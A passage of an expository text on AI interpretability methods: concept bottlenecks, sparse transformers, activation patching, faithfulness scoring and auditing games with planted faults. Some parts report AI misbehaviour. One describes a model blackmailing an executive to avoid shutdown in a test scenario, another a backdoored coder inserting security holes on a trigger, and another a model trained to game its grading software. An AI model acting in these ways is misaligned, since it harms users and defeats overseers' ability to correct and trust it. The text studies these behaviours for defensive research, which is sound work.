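The tie with COMPAS is weaker evidence about neural networks than it may appear. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could read the model if the company published it. Angelino and colleagues found that their rules did as well as random forests, which are much more complicated. But the best methods are right only two times in three, so the data probably contain little more for a complicated model to use.

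Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid a black box if a readable model performs as well. A weaker version would make companies report how accurate the best readable alternative is. Either rule would be reasonable for bail or credit scores, but neither would affect a coding assistant, because nobody can write a short list of rules that turns a request in English into a working program.

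### Concept bottlenecks

Images have the same difficulty, since a single pixel means nothing by itself. A concept bottleneck model deals with this by splitting the decision in two. One part of the network takes a picture of a bird and scores named concepts such as "red breast" and "forked tail". A second part predicts the species from those scores alone. A person can then read the scores, correct a wrong one and see whether the answer changes.

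This fails if the scores carry more information than their names suggest, a problem researchers call leakage. Suppose two equally common species of finch both have red breasts and don't differ on any other listed concept. Someone who knew only which concepts applied to a bird would have to guess its species, and would be right about half the time. But if the network gives "red breast" a score of 0.8 for one species and 0.9 for the other, the second part can tell them apart every time, because the score also encodes the species.

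*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage by comparing the model's accuracy with the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. For the finches, the model gets 100% where the limit is 50%, so the leakage is 50 percentage points. Testers can also correct the concept scores by hand. In a leaky model, this can make the answers worse, because the corrections erase the extra information that the second part relied on.

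Another measure comes from information theory. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the leakage from a concept to the final answer as

max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)),

where c is the true concept, ĉ is the network's score for it and y is the answer. I is the information that one quantity carries about another, and H(y) is the information needed to specify the answer. With two equally common finches, H(y) is 1 bit. The true concept carries 0 bits about the species and the score carries 1, so the leakage is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum. A similar formula measures how much extra information concept scores carry about each other.

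*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four designs, with one training run each.

| Design | Leakage from concepts to answer | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck (CBM) | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic (ProbCBM) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based (ECBM) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based design looks almost perfect only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Its concept scores contain nothing extra because the answer doesn't depend on them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this kind of route from image to answer a bypass. An inspector therefore has to check both that the answer depends on the concepts and that the concepts carry nothing else.

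A strict remedy is to round every score to yes or no before passing it on, as in the "hard" bottlenecks that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. The finches then get the same "yes", so the score no longer leaks information that distinguishes them. The network could still misuse a yes or no, for instance by marking one of the finches as having a forked tail, but anyone who compared the concept with the picture would notice.

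Rounding also lowers accuracy on the two finches from 100% to 50%, and the only way to recover it without leaks is to add a concept that distinguishes them. A bottleneck without leaks can be only as good as its list of concepts, which is a severe restriction for a system that has to talk about anything.

### Language models with most of their connections removed

OpenAI researchers tried an approach that doesn't need a list of concepts. Ordinary networks are hard for people to read largely because they tend to spread each concept over many units and use each unit for many concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, discouraged this by giving each unit very few connections.

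The researchers start with an ordinary small transformer and train it on Python code. After every adjustment of the weights, the software keeps the largest weights in each table and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks gradually, usually over the first half of training, until only about 1 weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. A unit that would normally take in 2,048 numbers then takes in only a handful, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept across many units.

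To test whether the resulting model was easier to read, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, software searched for the smallest subnetwork that could still do the task with the rest of the network frozen at its average activations. These subnetworks were roughly 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

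The subnetwork for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit detects that a quotation has opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Attention uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes.

Gao and colleagues tested their understanding of a subnetwork that closes brackets. The model has to write one closing bracket at the end of a simple list and two at the end of a list inside another list. It appears to average an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compare the average with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets, but the same two in 20 tokens give 0.1, so it writes only one. The researchers correctly predicted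 that long lists would cause this error. Long lists also caused it in ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that a readable model can sometimes reveal weaknesses in an unreadable one.

The researchers chose these three tasks for closer study because the subnetworks looked simple, yet each took about a day of a researcher's time. The bracket model has many more connections to the rest of the network than the explanation covers, and the researchers doubted anyone could have traced it without knowing the task in advance.

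### What sparsity costs

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. At that rate, a company that could train an ordinary model for $1 million would pay between $100 million and $1 billion to train an equally capable sparse one.

Better training methods could reduce this inefficiency, but some of it comes from hardware. Modern chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else, and scattered weights mostly have to run at the slower speed. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse networks of this kind are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They suggest a possible goal of building a series of readable models up to about the ability of GPT-3,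 which OpenAI released in 2020.

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes a model easier to read but also worse at predicting text. Making the model larger without adding nonzero weights improves both readability and prediction, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists that limit and the extra computation as unsolved. A post about the work from OpenAI's side, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the need to train a special model "a downside of our approach", but accepts it because it makes the subnetworks so clean.

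To save compute, researchers can train a small sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with translators between their activations. In one trial, researchers altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker on a second task. The researchers suggest using this method only for a narrow and important range of behaviour, such as deception. This would avoid building a readable version of the whole model, but the inspector would have to know in advance which behaviour to look for.

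### How readable the sparse models really are

Later work found that the small subnetworks can mislead. Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the reduction in subnetwork size. Drori then set a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a subnetwork of about 30 parts that got more than 95% right, although the model had no reason to have learned the task. The equivalent real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 parts. A search that can switch off any part can evidently assemble a mechanism that the full network doesn't use. Drori attributes the problem to the search, not the sparse training, so the models may still be more readable than ordinary ones.

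In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, collected the places in a text where this changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. If the rule was right, this should undo most of the effect of zeroing the weight, and restoring the weight everywhere else should undo little of it.

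On ten fresh samples of text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in one of Drori's reliably passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. The paper's abstract gives a higher range for the sparse models, 12 to 31%. The sparse models did much better than the ordinary ones, but at least five in six of the nonzero weights in the best model still had no short description that worked.

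Comparisons between models are also fragile. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted subnetworks from an ordinary transformer and one with three-quarters of its weights at zero, both trained to write steps of mathematical proofs. The two subnetworks shared many attention components, but no longer did when the researchers broke ties between equally ranked components at random. The overlap between their connections was low and sometimes close to chance. Whether the models "use the same mechanism" therefore depended on how ties were broken and whether components or connections were compared, and readers of the results might not be told about these choices.

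### Few active units instead of few connections

A design that takes less compute keeps the connections but lets only a few units respond at a time. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories. In their main model, each layer's ordinary block has 8,192 units, and only the eight with the largest activations for a given token pass anything on.

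To test readability, a language model described each unit based on the passages that activated it most strongly, then used the description to guess whether the unit would respond to new passages. It guessed correctly 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, where chance was 50%. The sparse model needed eight times as many units per layer to predict text as well as the ordinary one. A few of its units can also explain a prediction. In a story about a hungry boy looking for something to do, 11 units were enough to give the word "eat" 95% of the probability that the full model gave it.

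In five-layer models that write stories for small children, Korznikov and colleagues found that cutting the active units from 64 to eight required only about 2.3 times the width to keep the same quality. They think large readable models might not have to sacrifice performance, but that is a long extrapolation from these results.

### A language model sold as readable

The most ambitious claims in 2026 come from the company Guide Labs. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a model with 8 billion weights as the first that can trace every token it writes to the user's input, to concepts people understand and to its training data. According to the company's *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, a module near the output acts as a concept bottleneck, forcing each prediction through those concepts.

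The evidence differs from one claim to the next, and all of it is the company's own.

| What Guide Labs claims | What it offers in support | What an outsider could test |
|---|---|---|
| Every prediction goes through readable concepts | A description of the architecture | Whether the computation graph has a route around them, and how much the named concepts contribute |
| Performance is "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much data | Its own comparisons | The same tests on an ordinary model with the same data and computation |
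| Suppressing a concept removes it from the output | Worked examples | Success rates on new prompts, and any damage to unrelated abilities |
| Outputs can be traced to training data | Its own tracing method | Whether retraining without those documents changes the output |

The comparison with other models doesn't show how much performance is lost by making a model readable. Steerling may have had better data than the others, and an ordinary model trained the same way might have done better. The claim about training data varies. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* claims only to find the data that an output "resembles", and a document can resemble an output without having influenced it.

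Guide Labs has shown that at least some concepts affect what the model writes. In one example from its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), a prompt leads the model to give instructions for explosive devices, and suppressing the relevant concepts steers it away. This partly answers a commenter on the forum thread *Steerling-8B*, who worried that training the model to match labelled concepts could make it look readable even if those concepts didn't influence its decisions, but a few chosen examples can't show how often suppressing concepts works.

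Steerling also uses concepts that nobody named. *Steerling-8B Demo*, a third-party page for trying out the model, describes the model's activations as a mixture of known and unknown concepts, and Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50 concepts that the model formed by itself. The unnamed concepts presumably help the model write well, but they are also an obvious place for leakage. An inspector would want to know how much worse the model gets with all of them switched off. Even a perfect module near the output would show only which concepts led to the next token, not how the layers below computed them.

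### Splitting a system into modules

Developers can also make the system around the networks readable by dividing the work between modules that communicate in messages people can follow. A blueprint called G-CCACS, for example, combines modules for checking beliefs with built-in ethical rules, a procedure for passing difficult cases to people, and logs that nobody can alter. Its paper describes it as not yet implemented or tested, so its benefits and drawbacks have not been measured.

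Any such design depends on each module working only from the inputs it is supposed to use. Suppose a company splits its coding assistant into a planner, which reads the user's request and writes a plan in English, and a coder, which is supposed to write the program from the plan alone. Logs of sensible plans would look reassuring even if the coder did not use them, much as the energy-based model did not use its concepts. An inspector can alter the plan to test whether the coder uses it.

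| What the inspector does to the plan | Result if the boundary is real | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes it | The coder can't do the task | It still writes the right program |
| Swaps it for the plan from another request | The program matches the new plan | The program matches the original request |
| Changes one detail, such as "sort by date" to "sort by name" | Only that detail of the program changes | Nothing changes, or unrelated parts do |
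| Rewords it without changing the meaning | The program does the same thing | The program behaves differently |

Deleting the plan is the crudest of these tests. The coder might still complete an easy task by guessing, or fail only because it has never been given an empty plan. Swapping the plans for two requests avoids both problems, because each plan is normal and the requests require different programs. If the coder follows the swapped plan in 180 of 200 trials and the original request in the other 20, it is getting information from something other than the plan at least 10% of the time.

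Rewording checks for a code hidden in the plan, and has the same weakness as paraphrasing a chain of thought.

All four tests can miss a backdoor. If the coder can also see the user's request, it could follow the plan faithfully in every trial and still insert a security hole when a request contains its trigger. Before running any trials, the inspector should check the computation graph and the record of permissions to confirm that the plan is the coder's only input. Unlike the trials, this check covers every possible request. If the plan is the only input, the trigger can reach the coder only through the plan, where a monitor might see it.

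Closing the route also keeps the coder from seeing any useful detail that the planner left out. The company can measure the effect by running the same tasks with and without access to the original request. If the assistant completes 80% of them with access and 74% without, the readable boundary lowers the completion rate by six percentage points.

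## Testing whether an explanation of a network is true

The layers of an ordinary language model pass on unlabelled lists of numbers, not a written plan that an inspector could delete or swap. To learn how the model refuses a request or does addition, researchers have to work out which numbers matter and what they represent. This work, called mechanistic interpretability, usually produces a claim like "this part of the network does X". The claim names a place in the network and describes what happens there, and researchers can get one right and the other wrong.

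### Reading activations with a probe

Many claims about a network start with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the network's activations. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a model's tenth layer represents the language of a text. They run 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 French passages through the model, save the tenth layer's activations, and train the probe to separate the two groups. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the passage as Spanish if the sum is above zero. If the probe classifies 98% of new passages correctly, the layer contains information about the language.

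The model may still not use that information. The probe could be picking up accents and common short words, which reach the tenth layer whether or not anything later depends on them. An inspector also has to choose a concept before training a probe, so probes can't reveal concepts that nobody thought of.

### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds candidate concepts without anyone naming them first. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns a list of activations into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Each feature has a direction, which is a fixed list of numbers as long as the list of activations. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds the results to rebuild the original activations. Training minimises

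(squared error of the rebuilt activations) + λ × (sum of the feature values).

Suppose there are only two activations, 1.2 and 1.6, and three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild the activations exactly from 1.2 of the first feature and 1.6 of the second, or from 2.0 of the third alone. The feature values sum to 2.8 in the first case and 2.0 in the second, so training favours using the third feature alone. If that feature is active mostly in recipes, a researcher might label it "cooking".

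A language model usually writes and tests these labels, much as in Korznikov and colleagues' work on single units. A label can fit a feature's strongest examples and fail on the rest, so in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) also scored the labels on randomly chosen passages.

An SAE can score well even when its features aren't part of any mechanism the network learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers of many sizes with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings, these SAEs reconstructed activations about as accurately as SAEs trained on trained models, and their feature labels scored about as well. One likely reason for the high scores is that even random layers preserve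 information about which word they received, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to label.

Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from a random network. If labels scored 0.75 on a trained model and 0.72 on a random one, the 0.75 would be little evidence that the SAE had found anything the model learned.

### Changing activations and watching the output

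To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change that information and see whether the network's behavior changes. The most informative method is activation patching, shown below on a sentence that researchers have studied extensively.

1. Run the model on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". It should prefer "Mary".
2. Run it on a counterfactual version, in which Mary gives the apple and the right answer is "John". Save the activations.
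3. Run the first sentence again, but replace one part's activations with the saved ones.
4. If the model's preference moves towards "John", that part affects the choice between the names.

The counterfactual sentence determines what the experiment tests. If the researchers had replaced a name with a random one, they would have been looking for the parts that make the network more likely to output the right name than a random name, and those may be different parts.

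Ablation is a cruder method that sets a part's activations to zero, to their average or to noise. The network may never produce such values in normal use, so a wrong answer could simply mean that later layers can't handle them. Patching uses values that the part takes on another prompt, although combining them with the rest of the first run can still be unnatural.

Patching every connection takes one run per connection, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate all the effects in a few runs. These estimates are rough, so a common refinement averages the gradients over several steps between the two prompts.

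### Scoring a subnetwork

Researchers collect the parts that seem to matter into a subnetwork, neutralise everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour survives. The usual measure is faithfulness:

faithfulness = (subnetwork score − ablated score) / (full score − ablated score).

In the sentence about the apple, the score could be the network's raw next-token score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The ablated score is this difference when every part is neutralised. If the difference is 4.0 for the full network, 0.5 for the ablated network and 3.3 for the subnetwork, then faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80.

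The subnetwork's lead of 3.3 is an average, so it doesn't show that the subnetwork explains 80% of the behaviour. On 100 prompts, the subnetwork could match the full network's lead of 4.0 on 80 and do nothing on the other 20, leaving the lead at 0.5, since (80 × 4.0 + 20 × 0.5) / 100 = 3.3. If all 20 mention John before Mary, the explanation is wrong about a whole class of sentences.

Errors can also cancel out. If a subnetwork leaves out one part that adds 1.0 to the lead and another that subtracts 1.0, the score stays the same. Size matters too, because a subnetwork that keeps nine-tenths of the network may reach 0.80 without explaining anything. Even a small subnetwork with a perfect score only identifies which parts produce the behavior, so the researchers' account of what each part does could still be wrong.

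Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, deal with the problem of size by scoring each method at ten subnetwork sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. They then estimate

distance = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> |1 − f(k)| dk,

where f(k) is the faithfulness of the subnetwork that keeps a share k of the connections. This is the average gap between the subnetwork and the full model, so 0 is best. A separate measure, the area under the faithfulness curve, suits researchers who want only the parts that improve performance.

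As a control, Mueller and colleagues also gave the connections random importance scores and built subnetworks of the same sizes from those scores. The table compares these random subnetworks with those from the best method overall, a refined form of attribution patching, and those from a method that looks for similar activations without intervening.

| Task and model | Random | Refined attribution patching | Similarity only |
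|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Choosing the right name, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Simple multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Harder school science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.76 |

Attribution patching easily beat the random subnetworks, though by a smaller margin on the science questions, the most realistic of these tasks. The similarity method did worse than the random subnetworks in three of the 11 combinations of task and model, which is a good reason to distrust explanations that nobody has tested by intervention.

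### Networks built to order

A method can beat a random subnetwork without finding the right one, so researchers need to test it on a network whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, translates a short program into transformer weights, so its users know what every part does. But training rarely produces weights that look like Tracr's. The networks in InterpBench, a collection from 2024, have more realistic weights because researchers trained them to follow a chosen design.

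Mueller and colleagues trained an InterpBench-type network to choose the right name, then measured how well each method ranked the real connections above the others. Random scores gave an AUROC of 0.44, near the 0.5 expected from guessing. Versions of attribution patching that scored connections gave AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.81.

Patching every connection exactly, rather than approximating the effects with attribution patching, scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also see a more basic problem in testing one connection at a time. If two connections do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both look unimportant.

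The method with the best faithfulness overall scored 0.71 on the network with the known design. A simpler version, which neutralised connections with their average activations, scored 0.78, although it was less faithful on GPT-2 Small, with a distance of 0.29 against the first method's 0.03. So a faithful subnetwork isn't necessarily the one that the network's designers built. This is only one small network, but anyone can check the result because the design is known.

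Methods have improved since. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition on the same benchmark did particularly well by combining several methods and by discarding parts whose contribution was unstable.

### Testing what a part computes

To test a description of what a part does, researchers write the supposed procedure as a simple program and make the same change in the program and the network. Mueller and colleagues use addition with carrying as an example. For 17 + 25, the units add to 12, so the program carries a one and gets 42. For 30 + 47, it carries nothing. Someone who thinks two particular network features store the carry can test this in three steps.

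1. Run the program on 17 + 25, but take the carry from 30 + 47. It now gives 32.
2. Run the network on 17 + 25, but take the two features' values from its run on 30 + 47.
3. Check whether the network also gives 32.

The score is the share of such pairs on which the program and the network agree. For the carry, the best score in any layer was 65% in Llama 3.1 8B and 44% in the smaller Gemma 2 2B. By contrast, a hypothesis about how models store the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question scored up to 88% in Gemma. A low score could mean either that the hypothesis is wrong or that the researchers looked in the wrong features. The test also leaves out every prompt that the model gets wrong, so even a hypothesis with a perfect score wouldn't explain the model's mistakes.

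SAE features did no better on these tests than the raw activations. For the position of the answer in Llama, they scored 55% on average across layers, against 69% for raw activations. Distributed alignment search, which uses the hypothesis to learn its directions, did best overall. At the competition, more flexible methods that could transform and combine activations did even better. These gains should be interpreted with some care, because a flexible enough method could do part of the computation itself.

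### Incompatible explanations that pass the same tests

Several explanations of the same network can all get perfect scores. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations. One network computed "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

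The network had two hidden layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues found 85 subnetworks in it that gave the right answer every time. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logical steps, for a total of about 45,500. They also started with two candidate procedures and looked for ways to match them to the network's activations. They found 159 matches that scored perfectly under swaps like the one for the carry, including some for each procedure.

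Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by the subnetwork search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. Choosing the smallest subnetwork didn't single out one explanation either.

These are toy networks, and large models that must do thousands of things at once may have less room for alternatives. Méloux and colleagues accept this but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They did find 3,209 valid subnetworks in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

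They also consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation only needs to predict and control behaviour. This is hard to fault for "exclusive or", because there are only four possible inputs and every explanation predicts the right output for all of them. But two explanations of a language model may make the same predictions on every test prompt and different ones elsewhere, as counting open brackets and averaging them do once a list gets long. An inspector left with two explanations should therefore look for prompts on which their predictions differ, and run the model on those.

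### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

A much stricter test is whether an explanation helps to prove something about the network. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) examines small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. For lists of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, running the model on all 64<sup>4</sup> lists (about 16.8 million) would prove how accurate it is.

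An explanation can shorten the proof. Suppose the explanation is that attention focuses on the largest number and copies it to the output. A program can then check how strongly the larger number attracts attention in each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs, and how well the network copies each of the 64 numbers. The program assumes that everything the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as it could, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

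*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form as a verifier program that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance. A wrong explanation therefore produces a weak guarantee rather than a false one, such as "at least 30% accurate" for a model that is nearly always right. Gross and colleagues found they could grade explanations by how close the guaranteed accuracy was to the real accuracy.

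The worst-case assumption also makes the method hard to scale. Suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 5.0, and each unexplained part could reduce that lead by at most 1.5. With two unexplained parts, the lead is at least 2.0 and the proof succeeds. With four, the lead could be as low as −1.0 and the proof fails, even if the parts' effects nearly cancel out in practice. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of errors as a key obstacle and suggest replacing the worst case with estimates of the typical case, though this would give up the guarantee.

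Their transformers had a single attention layer and lacked the feedforward layers and normalization steps that current language models have. Even for these simpler models, they couldn't much shorten the part of the proof about copying. Accuracy is also an average, so a guarantee of 99.99% accuracy would not rule out a backdoor that a user almost never triggers.

### A claim about a shared workspace

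For large commercial models, researchers have to rely on interventions and good controls. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) makes an unusually broad claim about Anthropic's Claude models. It argues that a model can use a small set of its representations to answer questions about its own processing and to reason in several steps, while most of its computation happens elsewhere. The idea comes from a theory of human consciousness. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the rest of the computation to the brain activity that adjusts a reader's posture without the reader noticing.

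To find these representations, Gurnee and colleagues used a method they call the Jacobian lens. They calculated how a small change to a layer's activations would affect the network's last layer, for the current token and all later ones. They then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a table of numbers, J, for each layer. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and applying the network's own step for scoring tokens gives a ranked list of words that those activations tend to make the model write, now or later. Averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from the word's role in one prompt.

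One of the researchers' prompts is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. This is only a reading, and they tested several other explanations for it.

| Alternative account | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't use "spider" | Replace the "spider" direction with "ant" | The answer changes from 8 to 6; such swaps worked on 70% of 50 prompts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
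| The "spider" direction already contains some "8" | Swap the answers directly and compare | Swapping the animal takes effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17% |
| Any representation of the concept would work as well | Split an independent probe into the part that lens directions can express and the rest | Swaps worked in 61% of trials with the lens part and 28% with the rest |
| Removing anything would do similar damage | Switch off the attention heads that spread these representations, or equally many random heads | Reports of a planted concept fell from 54% to 9%; random heads caused no drop |

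The test with the split probe is the most convincing. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the probe's variation, yet swapping it produced most of the effect. When the researchers held the lens directions fixed, swapping the rest of the probe worked in only 6% of trials, so that remainder seems to act mostly through the lens directions.

Another experiment shows why reading activations isn't enough. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whatever the task. Replacing that representation with the one for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the passage's language. When it was asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it was asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A probe would have found the language in every case, but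 it would not have shown that the model used this representation for only some of the tasks.

The claim doesn't hold in every case. In a test with countries, months, animals and number words, swapping one item for another gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the swap was twice as strong. Most failures occurred when the lens had barely shown the original word. The lens also has only one direction per token, so it can miss concepts that take several words to express.

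Gurnee and colleagues also used the method to study evaluation awareness. In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, it said in 71% of runs that the scenario was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. These results give an estimate of how much evaluation awareness affects behaviour, but only for one scenario and an older model.

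Anthropic invited comments from outside researchers, including the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), written with colleagues, they objected that the first draft hadn't shown "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then fed the model blends of two country names. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they switched sharply from one country to the other as the proportions changed. Dehaene and Naccache still see differences from the brain. For example, the same units in the model carry both workspace and other content.

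An inspector can check whether the swaps change the answers without settling whether "workspace" is the right word. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude, but Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced some of the findings on a model with published weights. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the workspace, as continuing a Spanish passage does, so they don't think monitoring the workspace alone is enough.

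### Predicting how an answer would change

Most inspectors want to explain behaviour that nobody has set up as an experiment. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability tools help explain such behaviour. They collected surprising replies to prompts, mostly from real chatbot users, and had an AI agent edit each prompt to find out what had caused the reply.

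For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short function that multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down and adds its second input. With inputs of 10 and 2, the function gives a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", such mistakes appeared in only 1 of 30 replies, so the original names had evidently misled the model.

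The researchers turned these experiments into questions for a second AI, usually Claude Opus 4.8. Given the original conversation and a proposed edit, it estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was 15 points or less. In some runs, the predictor could also use one of three tools up to five times: an SAE with labelled features, a model that describes activations in words, or a model that answers questions about them.

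None of the tools helped the predictor make better predictions overall. This held for two target models and for predictors from three companies, even after an overnight search for better instructions and settings. The tools sometimes helped, but they misled the predictor about as much. They usually showed both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour it might have caused, but almost never the connection between them. For edits that did change the behaviour, descriptions of the activations stated such a connection in only 0.6% of cases.

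This is strong evidence against relying on these tools to explain a particular answer, but not against patching or swaps. Karvonen and colleagues excluded interventions because changing the prompt or the activations would come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to predict. They also don't know how high the best possible predictor could score, since some effects may be impossible to foresee.

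The tools may not be needed even to suggest ideas for later testing. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour, and found that Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

They also trained models to predict how edits would change their own answers. Training made the models about as good at this as Opus. But a different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so the researchers found no sign that a model has special access to the causes of its own behaviour.

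The same kinds of tools have clearly helped auditors find hidden behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because narrow fine-tuning often leaves a concept in the activations that isn't in the prompt, such as a secret word, and an auditor can spot it without understanding what causes what. But when Gemma misread the function, everything that caused the error was already in the prompt.

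## Testing the inspectors with planted faults

Nobody knows how many hidden faults a commercial model has, so an ordinary audit can't show how many the inspectors missed. Researchers measure this by planting faults in their own models and asking inspectors to find them.

### How an auditing game works

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden fault into a language model, and another team investigates the model without knowing what the fault is. Researchers call the altered model a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. How much we can learn from the result depends on the rules of the game.

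If the inspectors plant the fault themselves, they may pick a kind that their tools handle well. A separate team that wins when the inspectors lose will look for faults that the tools miss. A test with such a team resembles an audit of a dishonest developer more than an audit of an honest one whose model has picked up a fault by accident, because nobody has tried to hide an accidental fault.

The organisers also decide what the inspectors may use. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, distinguishes between searching the training data, trying to draw the fault out with prompts, and analysing weights and activations. Organisers usually set a time limit too, and may ban shortcuts that wouldn't be available in a real audit, such as comparing several test models made by the same team.

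They then have to define what counts as finding the fault. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe what it has learned in training. It was tried on a test model with 52 habits that all served one hidden aim, getting high scores from the software that grades replies during training. Across 100 questions, the model described 16 of the habits but never mentioned the aim. This counts as a success only if the referee accepts any bad habit as the fault, rather than requiring the aim behind them.

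Finally, the organisers can include models with no planted fault. If every model has a fault, an inspector who always answers "faulty" is never wrong, and nobody learns how often inspectors raise false alarms.

### Four teams and one hidden aim

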